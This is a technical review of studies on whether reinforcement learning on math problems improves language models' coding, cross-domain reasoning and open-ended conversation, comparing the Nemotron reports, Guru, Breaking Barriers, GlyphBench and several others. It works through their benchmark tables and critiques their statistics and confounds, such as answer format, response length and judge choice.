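A weak starting model has more easy gains to make. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the training on models that were better at coding from the start. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on up to 2.2 million R1 solutions to math and programming problems. Their best version scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v5 before any RL, compared with 37.6% for the DeepSeek model of the same size.

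They then ran four stages of math RL, raising the limit on response length from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000. The first stage barely changed the coding score. The second raised it to about 52%, and by the end of the fourth it was 53.5%, a gain of 4.7 points from math alone. On v6 the gain was 4.2 points. A weaker version began 5.5 points behind in coding but was 1.6 points behind after the third stage, so it had gained more from the same math problems.

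The size of the gain depended heavily on training details. One was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's attempts are. At temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0, the coding score at the end of the second stage was 1.3, 3.3 and 2.8 points above the starting model's. Another was how the fourth stage treated responses that ran over the length limit. Math RL had raised the v6 score by a total of 4.2 points when the researchers counted these responses as wrong, but by 1.3 points when they ignored them. Doubling the length limit at test time did not close this gap, so cut-off answers can't fully explain it. Since such choices can change the result by almost as much as the effect itself, a single run gives only a rough estimate of how much math RL helps with coding.

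Liu, Yang and colleagues also gave their math-only models up to 128 attempts at each programming problem. The models stayed ahead of their starting versions as the number of attempts rose, which suggests that math RL did more than make them consistent on problems they could already solve occasionally. It also helped with some problems that the starting models almost never solved.

### When other training comes first

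Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, moved math to the middle of a longer sequence. They began with Qwen3 base models, gave them SFT on solutions that DeepSeek's models had written, and then ran five stages of RL:

1. **Human feedback (RLHF):** training against a reward model, on prompts that excluded math and competitive programming.
2. **Instruction following:** prompts with checkable constraints, such as a word limit.
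3. **Math.**
4. **Code:** competitive programming problems.
5. **Software engineering:** repairs to real repositories. Another language model judged how closely each repair matched the human one.

The general stages came first so that they would not overwrite specialized skills. RLHF made responses less repetitive and long-winded, which left more of the length limit for useful reasoning and reduced the number of math steps needed. Instruction-following training slightly harmed reasoning, so the researchers placed it before math and code RL, which made up for the loss. Math came before code because it made the code stage more stable. Faulty tests make rewards noisier in code than in math.

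The researchers trained two "thinking" models (8B and 14B), which always reason at length before answering, and a "unified" 8B model, which can also answer immediately. The table shows how much each stage changed their scores, in percentage points.

| RL stage | LiveCodeBench v5: 8B thinking | 8B unified | 14B thinking | SWE-bench Verified: 8B thinking | 8B unified | 14B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
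| RLHF | +10.7 | +11.0 | +9.1 | +3.1 | +2.1 | +4.3 |
| Instruction following | −1.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Math | +2.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Code | +3.1 | +4.7 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Software engineering | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +5.2 | +5.6 | +3.5 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. Wang and colleagues tested their models on it with Agentless, a fixed procedure for finding the relevant files, writing a repair and checking it. The model doesn't plan its own actions or use tools, so these scores measure how well it repairs code in a real project but not how well it works as an agent.

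Wang and colleagues conclude that math RL improved both coding benchmarks, but the evidence is weak. The model that gained the most on LiveCodeBench gained the least on SWE-bench Verified. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a difference between two scores is up to about 1.4 points on either benchmark, so even the two largest changes at the math stage could be noise.

The drop from the earlier reports is clearer when the models are in order of their coding scores before math RL:

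| Model | LiveCodeBench v5 before math RL | Change in LiveCodeBench v5 | Change in AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 37.6 | +6.8 | +13.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 7B | 48.8 | +4.7 | +15.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 53.1 | +5.5 | +13.2 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B thinking | 69.0 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B unified | 70.2 | +0.4 | +6.7 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B thinking | 75.3 | −0.1 | +1.0 |

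The 14B model in the last row hardly improved at math, so it had little to transfer. The same explanation doesn't fit the unified 8B model, which gained 6.7 points on AIME 2025 and almost nothing in coding. All three models still had room to improve at coding, because code RL raised their scores immediately afterwards.

Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to their models' strong general reasoning before the math stage. Much of that strength probably came from RLHF, which added 9 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench v5 without any math or competitive programming prompts, more than the math and code RL stages combined. Math RL may have helped the earlier models partly by curbing the same rambling and repetition. In an early version of the project, Wang and colleagues put math and code before RLHF, but they published no coding scores for that order.

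The software engineering scores rose mainly when the models trained on software engineering. The code stage, which used thousands of programming contest problems, changed them by only −0.1 to +1.0 points, so it would be surprising if math problems helped the models much more with repairing real repositories.

### A pipeline without a math stage

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the separate math stage. The model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. After SFT, training went through instruction following, a mixed stage (science questions, tool use and structured output), distillation, RLHF, long documents, code and finally software engineering.

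The researchers argue that no single order of training stages suits every model, and that developers should choose the one in which the stages interfere least with each other. For example, they moved instruction-following training to the front because it can make responses less appealing to people, and RLHF could repair this later without undoing much of the instruction following.

Math still had a large role. The SFT data included 2.6 million solutions to competition math problems without tools and 1.8 million with Python, and math problems returned in the distillation stage. In that stage, the model wrote its own responses, and a teacher model scored each token by how much more or less likely the teacher was than the model to write it. The teacher for math was the model's own checkpoint from just after SFT, which was already strong at math. In a test on math alone, distillation raised the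 AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25.

The finished model scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 74.6% for the 14B model from the previous report. A developer can therefore get strong results in competitive programming without a separate math RL stage. Math training may still have helped the model's coding, since it had learned from millions of math solutions by other means. Yang and colleagues don't report coding scores after each stage, so the contribution of the math problems in the distillation stage is unknown.

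The researchers did measure one kind of transfer within software engineering. Training the model to write repairs without tools raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 41.9% to 44.3% in a version of the Agentless procedure. In OpenHands, where the model works as an agent that searches files, edits them and runs tests, the score rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. They take this as evidence that better repair skills carry over to agents, but a one-point change is too small to distinguish from noise.

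### Why math RL helps with programming contests

Many contest problems are partly mathematical, so math RL might only teach the mathematics they require. To check this, Chen and colleagues sorted the LiveCodeBench v5 problems by topic, using LeetCode's tags where available and labels from OpenAI's o4-mini otherwise. Math RL improved performance on every topic, but most on math, counting and combinatorics. Performance on simulation, string and graph problems improved considerably more once the models trained on code.

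Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their unified 8B model. Math RL helped mainly with math, graph and geometry problems, and little with strings and data structures. But the model's overall gain on their version of LiveCodeBench v6 was 0.7 points, or about three of 454 problems, which is far too few to divide among five topics. The two studies' results on graph problems also differ.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, trained models on math or on code and found that each improved performance in the other domain. The gains depended more on a problem's difficulty than on its topic, and were largest on problems that the starting model already solved fairly often. The researchers read the improved responses and found clearer structure, more attention to edge cases and fewer final answers based on faulty intermediate steps, but no knowledge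 that the starting model had lacked.

They somewhat overstate the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues also reported gains in every topic. Math RL could make a model more careful in general and also teach it some useful combinatorics.

A broad improvement of almost any kind would also produce the link with difficulty. Suppose that training multiplies the odds of solving every problem by 1.65. A success rate of 5% then rises to 8%, 50% rises to 62%, and 95% rises to 97%. Problems of middling difficulty gain most, even though the odds improved equally for all of them. The link is therefore evidence against a narrow explanation by topic, but it doesn't identify what improved. Difficulty and topic may also overlap, if the math-heavy problems were the ones the models solved about half the time. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare gains on mathematical and other problems with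 the same starting success rate, which neither team reports.

Longer reasoning may partly explain why math RL improves coding. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' experiment, the first math stage shortened responses from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000 and did not improve coding, while the second let them grow again and produced most of the gain. Wang and colleagues' unified model also produced longer responses after math RL and did better on medium-difficulty problems. But RLHF had earlier shortened that model's reasoning sharply while its coding score rose by 11 points, so length alone can't explain the gains, and how the model uses the extra tokens must also matter.

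If math RL, code RL and RLHF all strengthen some of the same general habits, most of the improvement will appear in whichever stage comes first. This would explain why math RL helped less after RLHF, and why code RL improved math in Liu, Wang and colleagues' experiment but not in Chen and colleagues' models, which had already trained on math. It would also mean that math RL adds little to competitive programming once a model has had extensive RL of other kinds. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model with math RL first and another with code RL first, then comparing what each stage adds in each position. None of the four Nvidia reports includes that experiment.

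## Studies across many domains: where the gains stop

Five studies tested whether RL gains extend beyond programming contests to areas such as law, medicine, finance, logic puzzles, tables and tool use. In two of the studies, math RL raised LiveCodeBench scores by about 3 percentage points. Math RL had almost no effect on tool use. Results conflict for subjects that depend on factual knowledge, partly because many models failed to give answers the graders could read.

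### Eighteen released models

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released RL models with their starting models. They began with 466 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and kept those with public RL data and a starting model that could already follow instructions. Fourteen of the 18 have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Of the 16 benchmarks, four test math, seven test code and five test what the researchers call knowledge-intensive reasoning: two in medicine and one each in law, finance and checking claims against tables.

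On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Models trained only on math gained 2.18 points in math and 4.77 in code. Models trained on math, code or both lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tasks.

Hu and colleagues explain this pattern by the kind of reasoning each domain needs. They describe reasoning in math and code as structured, meaning that it follows definite logical steps in a formal notation. They describe reasoning in law, finance and medicine as unstructured, because it has no fixed sequence of steps and requires interpretation, background knowledge and tolerance of ambiguity. They conclude that RL gains transfer between structured domains but not from structured to unstructured ones.

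The averages only weakly support that conclusion because five of the 18 models changed by more than 20 points inside or outside their training domains. Without those five, the average gain in the training domain is 1.49 points and the average change elsewhere is +0.04. However, the median change elsewhere over all 18 models is a loss of about 2.5 points, which suggests a small decline in the typical model.

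The averages for particular kinds of training depend on even fewer models. The 2.18-point figure covers four of the five math-trained models. One of the four, OREAL-7B, went from 20.4% to 80.9% on the short Python problems in MBPP, which accounts for much of the group's gain in code. The average leaves out the larger OREAL-32B, whose score on HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, fell from 65.2% to 10.4%. Similarly, the reported 15.44-point gain in math for code-trained models comes mostly from one model, whose score on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. The 11.4% surely understates what its starting model could do.

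Some starting models did much worse than random guessing. PubMedQA has three possible answers and TabFact has two, so guessing would score about 33% and 50%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the starting model for one code-trained model, scored 7.6% and 4.3%, and OREAL-7B's starting model scored 14.4% and 8.6%. (The paper's text gives another model's PubMedQA score as 3.26%, but its full results show 32.6%, which is about chance.) RL can also lower a model's score to below chance. Skywork-o1, trained on math and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact.

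Scores like these suggest the same answer-format failures as in the controlled experiments. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar case in math, where a base model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it did not follow the answer template. It scored 55% after supervised fine-tuning trained it to use the template.

### One small model, three kinds of training

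The released models differ in their training data, methods and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They used GRPO to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one on math, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions, with 40,000 problems for each. The table omits two coding benchmarks on which every copy scored below 4%.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | Start | Math RL | Code RL | Knowledge RL |
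|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| AMC 2023 (math) | 68.3 | 68.8 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| USACO (code) | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
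| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Math RL raised scores on six of the seven coding benchmarks by up to 4 points. On LiveCodeBench and HumanEval, the math-trained copy beat the code-trained one, whose scores had fallen. But the math-trained copy's average score on everything outside math, weighted by the number of questions, fell by 1.81 points.

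The researchers describe the transfer as one-way. Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved math, but training on math or code did not improve knowledge-intensive tasks. They suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the main components of structured reasoning, so practicing unstructured reasoning helps with both.

The individual scores support a simpler explanation, that RL of any kind may have changed how this small model answers MedQA and FinBench questions. After math RL, PubMedQA and TabFact rose slightly and LegalBench barely moved, so the decline came from MedQA and FinBench. All three copies got worse on those two benchmarks, and the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions lost the most on both. Since that copy's practice with unstructured reasoning didn't protect its scores, the structure of math problems probably isn't what lowered them.

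Law and medicine also require facts that a model can't learn from math problems. PubMedQA and TabFact normally supply the abstract or table that the question is about, whereas MedQA tests what the model remembers. Missing knowledge could explain the small gains on PubMedQA and TabFact and the small loss on MedQA, although differences of 1 to 3 points are too small to establish from a single training run.

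Hu and colleagues tried to measure structure directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1,470 of the benchmark tasks, and GPT-4o labeled each step of its reasoning as planning, execution, verification or one of five other types. The researchers then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence:

J(P, Q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains, and J is zero if the mixes are identical. J was 0.18 between math and code, 0.29 between math and the knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and those tasks. Math is much closer to the knowledge-intensive tasks than code is. If gains transferred because the steps were similar, math RL should have helped more with those tasks than code RL did, but each did better on some of the five benchmarks.

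A second starting model showed almost the opposite pattern. After math RL, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score outside math rose by 1.41 points. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. The gap between the gains inside and outside math was about the same as for the first model, which the paper emphasizes, but improvement in both areas is evidence for some transfer even when the amounts differ.

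Hu and colleagues also report that transfer weakens as training continues. They trained the 1.5B model on math for two passes through the data and tested it every 100 steps. After 100 steps, it had gained 1.7 points in math and lost 0.3 in other domains. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5, so the gap between math and the other domains had grown from 2.1 to 6.2 points. They attribute this to overfitting, but over 70% of the widening came from further improvement in math rather than further losses in other domains.

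Their math runs are also inconsistent with each other, for unexplained reasons. After one pass through the data, the longer run scored 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 87.1% in the main run and 84.2% before training. The testing procedure may have changed, which would make comparisons with the original starting scores unreliable but would matter less to the trend within the longer run.

### Which domains need their own training data

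*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a collection of about 92,000 automatically checkable problems in six domains. The domains are math, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which a model predicts a program's input or output without running it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from each domain separately, and on all 18,000 together.

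Models improved at math, code and science after training on other domains. They improved much less at logic, simulation and table problems unless they had trained on problems of that kind. Training on other domains also helped considerably less with harder math and coding benchmarks, such as AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, than with easier ones, such as MATH500 and HumanEval.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the base models saw in pretraining, their original training on huge amounts of text. The models had seen a great deal of math, code and science, so RL on almost anything could bring that knowledge out. They had seen far fewer logic grids and had to learn to solve them during RL. If so, transfer would depend more on how familiar the target domain is to the model than on how structured it is, since logic puzzles are as structured as anything in the collection.

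However, the researchers did not measure how much of each domain the models had seen, and answer format could produce a similar pattern. They tried to rule out format by training until accuracy leveled off and repeating the experiment with the larger model, which follows instructions better. But format may still have affected the results on Zebra Puzzles, which require a model to fill in a grid from clues and return it in a particular data format. Two 7B models that other groups had trained mainly on math scored 1.0% and 0.6%, while Guru-7B, trained on the whole collection, scored 39.4%. Grading gives partial credit, so even a badly wrong grid should earn some points. Scores this close to zero suggest that the math-trained models rarely produced a readable grid.

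The same doubt applies to the claim that RL taught the models a new skill. Cheng, Hao and colleagues gave the models many attempts per problem. The 7B base model caught up with Guru-7B on AIME at 64 attempts, but neither base model caught up on Zebra Puzzle. If a base model hardly ever writes a valid grid, extra attempts won't show whether it could have solved the puzzle.

They also tested whether harder math problems transfer better. After 200 steps on a filtered set of harder problems, the 7B model's best AIME 2024 score was 21.7%, compared with 15.8% for the unfiltered set. But its best HumanEval score was lower, at 73.1% compared with 82.3%, and its LiveCodeBench score was about the same. HumanEval has only 164 problems, each attempted once, so the difference is about 15 problems. These results suggest that the best data for raising math scores may be worse for transfer.

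Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, measured how much training on each domain helps the others. They used Guru's problems in five domains and replaced its science questions. When they trained on one domain at a time, training on tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, while training on math raised it by 5.0. Math was among the least useful sources overall. The researchers think this is because base models have already been trained on so much math and code that further training improves existing skills without helping in other domains.

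Their result is compatible with Guru's, because a familiar domain could gain from training on other domains even if training on it does little for them. However, each single-domain run lasted only about 31 steps, with two passes over 1,000 problems at 64 problems per step. Runs this short may mainly show which domain teaches a small model the required answer format fastest.

### Math, code and games from the same checkpoint

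GlyphBench is a collection of over 360 text-based game tasks in which a model sees a grid of symbols and chooses moves. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, 100 difficult math problems or 100 programming problems. All three runs used the same learning rate, batch size and number of attempts per problem. They then tested the models on 3,100 puzzles and short problems from Reasoning Gym, which generates questions in areas such as algebra, graphs and geometry.

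With up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, the starting model solved 56.04% of the problems, the code-trained model 58.98%, the math-trained model 62.29% and the game-trained model 63.48%. The abstract presents this as evidence that games can transfer better than math or code. But the game-trained model led the math-trained model by only 1.19 points, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02. That interval covers uncertainty in the test but not variation between training runs, and each condition had only one run. Math training was ahead when the limit was about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the difference at 16,000 was inconclusive.

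A large part of the gains may come from finishing answers within the token limit rather than from learning to reason about graphs or algebra. The starting model hit the 32,000-token limit in 22.55% of its answers, and the game-trained model did so in 6.54%. If a little under half of the additional finished answers were correct, they would account for the game-trained model's whole gain of 7.4 points. Math and code training also reduced the number of unfinished answers.

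The researchers ran harder tests on only the starting and game-trained models. Accuracy on recent math competitions barely changed, going from 78.55% to 78.42%. The score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and the score on a version of SWE-bench Pro rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, but neither SWE-bench change is statistically significant. A clear gain on short puzzles therefore didn't bring a clear gain in software engineering. Because the researchers didn't run these tests on a math-trained model, we can't tell whether math training would have improved software engineering more.

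### Whether the domains interfere with each other

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, trained their model much more before RL, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples of math, code, science, conversation and tool use. They then used RL to train five copies on one domain each for 400 steps, and a sixth on all five domains together for 1,000 steps. Because the starting model had already been trained on the main kinds of answer, its scores are a better baseline than those of an untuned base model.

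| Benchmark (scores in %) | Start | Math RL | Code RL | Science RL | Instruction RL | Agent RL | Mixed RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
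| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.5 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 90.9 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

Math RL raised scores on LiveCodeBench by 3.7 points on v5 and 2.6 on v6. It raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 15.8 points, more than RL on science questions did. Wang, Long and colleagues suggest that GPQA-Diamond depends more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge. In tool use, only the copy of the model trained on tool use improved by more than a point.

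Math was not an especially good source of coding gains. Training on tool use added 7.0 points on LiveCodeBench v5, and training on instruction following added 4.9. This fits the Nemotron-Cascade results, in which training on human preferences improved competitive programming more than math RL did. Some of the coding gain from math RL seems to be available from several other kinds of RL.

Mixing the domains did little harm to benchmark scores. The mixed copy beat the specialists in math, instruction following and tool use, but scored about 2 points below the code specialist on both versions of LiveCodeBench. Training it took 63.7% of the computing time of the five separate runs combined.

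When Wang, Long and colleagues asked each model to judge its own solutions, the math-trained and mixed copies scored lower than the starting model. Shown the full reasoning behind each answer, the starting model averaged 83.3 out of 100 over four benchmarks, the math-trained copy 77.0 and the mixed copy 58.1. On GPQA-Diamond, the math-trained copy solved many more questions than before, yet its judging score fell from 73.4 to 56.2. The copy trained on tool use had the best average, 91.1, perhaps because it had learned to check the result of each action before taking the next. Since each model judged a different set of solutions, the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model can get better at answering questions while getting worse at checking its own reasoning.

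### Where the studies agree and conflict

Math RL raised LiveCodeBench scores by similar amounts in *Breaking Barriers* and *To Mix or To Merge* (2.8 and 3.7 points), even though the starting models were very different. These gains are at the low end of those in the earlier experiments and Nvidia's records. The studies also agree that some tasks need their own training. Math RL did little for logic grids or tool use, both of which require a kind of output that math problems never do.

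The studies mainly disagree about whether math RL helps with tasks that require knowledge. Hu and colleagues found no benefit in law, medicine and finance, but Wang, Long and colleagues found a large one in science, as did Huan and colleagues in their controlled experiment. The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the disagreement. A physics question on GPQA-Diamond can depend on careful calculation, while a question about a drug's side effects depends mostly on knowing the answer. If so, math RL stops helping when a task requires facts that the model lacks, and the division between structured and unstructured reasoning only roughly separates the tasks that benefit from those that don't.

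The studies also disagree about mixing domains. In Guru, the mixed run matched or beat the single-domain runs, but it used six times as many problems. Hu and colleagues' mixed run used a third as many problems from each domain as their single-domain runs, and its math score was 3.6 points lower than the starting model's. The amount of math training could explain part of that difference.

The studies also disagree about whether training on math and training on code change a model's weights in similar directions. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared the weight updates computed for different domains during training and found that those for math and code were the least alike. Wang, Long and colleagues compared the total change in weights after training and found that the changes from math, code and science were more similar in direction than those from the other domains. Their model had already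 been fine-tuned extensively in all three. One of the two models Yang, Liu and colleagues used started as a base model that still had to learn how to answer, so its early updates may have reflected each domain's format as much as its reasoning.

All five studies use tasks whose answers a program or a small model can check. None of them covers open-ended conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* found that the gains from using a verifier in such conversation level off regardless of the prompts.

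## Experiments that vary the reward as well as the problems

Math RL and preference training, in which a reward model scores the responses, use different problems and different rewards. If preference training produces better advice or essays, we can't tell from comparing the two alone whether the problems or the reward made the difference.

*Where and What to Reward?*, by Yin and three colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the problems. In the main experiment, math RL improved open-ended conversation 45% to 71% as much as chat training did. Chat training nearly matched math RL at math and code, so much of the gain that other studies credit to mathematics may come from RL on almost anything. Math RL's effect on conversation was much smaller when the starting model could already follow instructions, at most 17% of the improvement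 from chat training.

### Crossing prompts with rewards

Yin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, from one of three pools:

- **Math:** competition problems.
- **Web:** questions with reference answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering.
- **Chat:** open-ended requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.

The runs used a verifier or a reward model to score the responses. A program verified answers to the math problems, and a small language model verified answers to the web questions. The chat prompts have no reference answers, so no run combined them with a verifier.

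Every run used PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces responses that earn more reward than predicted. Training took 60 iterations, with 1,024 prompts per iteration, one response per prompt and a limit of 3,072 tokens.

| Prompts and reward (scores in %) | MATH500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
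| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation. A language model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the win rate. The AlpacaEval figure is corrected for length, because judge models tend to prefer longer answers.

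Math RL with a verifier raised AlpacaEval by 25.6 points and Arena-Hard by 37.7, so Yin and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that gains in conversation require a reward model. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same math problems added only 4.4 and 1.6 points. Then switching from math to chat prompts, still with the reward model, added another 26.9 and 13.6. When the changes are made in this order, the switch of prompts accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between math RL and chat training.

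The reward mattered more on the web questions, where replacing the verifier added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval and 7.8 on Arena-Hard. A reward model can only improve qualities that vary among the responses it scores. Correct explanations of a business question may vary more in ways people care about than correct solutions to a competition problem do, which would explain the larger gain.

### How much of the conversational gain math RL produces

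One way to measure transfer is to divide the gain from math RL by the gain from training on open-ended tasks directly:

share = (score after math RL − starting score) / (score after open-ended RL − starting score)

The table applies this to Yin and colleagues' three starting models and to a similar experiment in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That experiment used 10,000 prompts per run, and its open-ended score is an average over five benchmarks.

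| Starting model | Benchmark | Start | Math RL | Open-ended RL | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Five benchmarks | 9.6 | 22.6 | 31.1 | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
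| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

The share also depends on when training stops. For the 4B model on AlpacaEval, it was about 60% after five passes through the prompts, 62% after ten and 45% after fifteen. Math RL had produced nearly all of its gain by the fifth pass, but the gain from chat training kept growing.

Base models often don't stop generating, a weakness that almost any RL could fix. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the 4B base model's responses reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after math RL. If all those unfinished responses lost, and the newly finished ones won at the trained model's rate of 64%, finishing would explain about 14 of the 37.7 points gained. Other gains may come from equally basic habits, such as addressing the user's request instead of continuing the text.

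The Llama result fits this explanation, because an instruction-tuned model already has those habits. Llama also learned less math, gaining 3.2 points on MATH500 compared with 8.2 for Qwen3-4B, so it had less to transfer. But for each point gained on MATH500, its AlpacaEval score rose only a quarter as much as Qwen's. The change on Arena-Hard is small enough to be noise.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025), math RL gave a base model most of the improvement in conversation and creative writing that chat RL did, even though the paper's four math-trained models scored well below its chat-trained ones. Three of the four had learned mainly by imitating written solutions. The fourth, a SimpleRL model, was trained from Qwen2.5-7B with math RL and averaged 25.5 over four benchmarks. The chat-trained models in the paper's best-known comparisons had first imitated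 another model's chat responses, but Bhaskar and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on chat with RL alone. That version averaged 35.3, and the base model averaged −6.5 (one benchmark, WildBench, allows negative scores). The gain from math RL was therefore about 77% of the gain from chat RL, although two teams trained the two models with different recipes, and WildBench accounts for over half of the math-trained model's improvement.

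Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) found no such transfer in *CARE-RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on math alone and tested it on WildBench, creative writing and ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that need long answers. Its math average rose from 53.5 to 61.7, but its chat average went from 37.9 to 37.0, a change within the noise of the evaluation. The model's starting math score was similar to that of Yin and colleagues' base model, and the math training clearly worked, so neither explains why the two studies disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters (small added matrices) for one pass through 8,000 problems, while Yin and colleagues made fifteen passes through 5,000. The chat benchmarks, judges and sampling settings also differed, and no experiment has tested which of these differences matters.

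We can draw only limited conclusions from these figures because they depend on model judges. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead of chat training over math RL on AlpacaEval shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, though the order did not change. They did not rescore the base model, so we can't calculate the share under the second judge. A reward model and a model judge may also favor the same features of a response for reasons that an expert reader would not share.

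### What chat training does for math and code

Only 4.4% of Yin and colleagues' chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet the chat-trained 4B model scored 79.2% on MATH500, three problems behind the math-trained model. It also gained 23.8 points on HumanEval, compared with 24.4 after math RL. If the study had trained on math alone, that 24-point gain would have looked like transfer from mathematics. Preference training also helped with code in the Nemotron-Cascade records.

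Jiang and colleagues also found that open-ended training raised the average over six math benchmarks from 46.1% to 49.8%, a gain 64% as large as the one from training on math itself. It did not improve coding, where the HumanEval score went from 66.5% to 66.0%.

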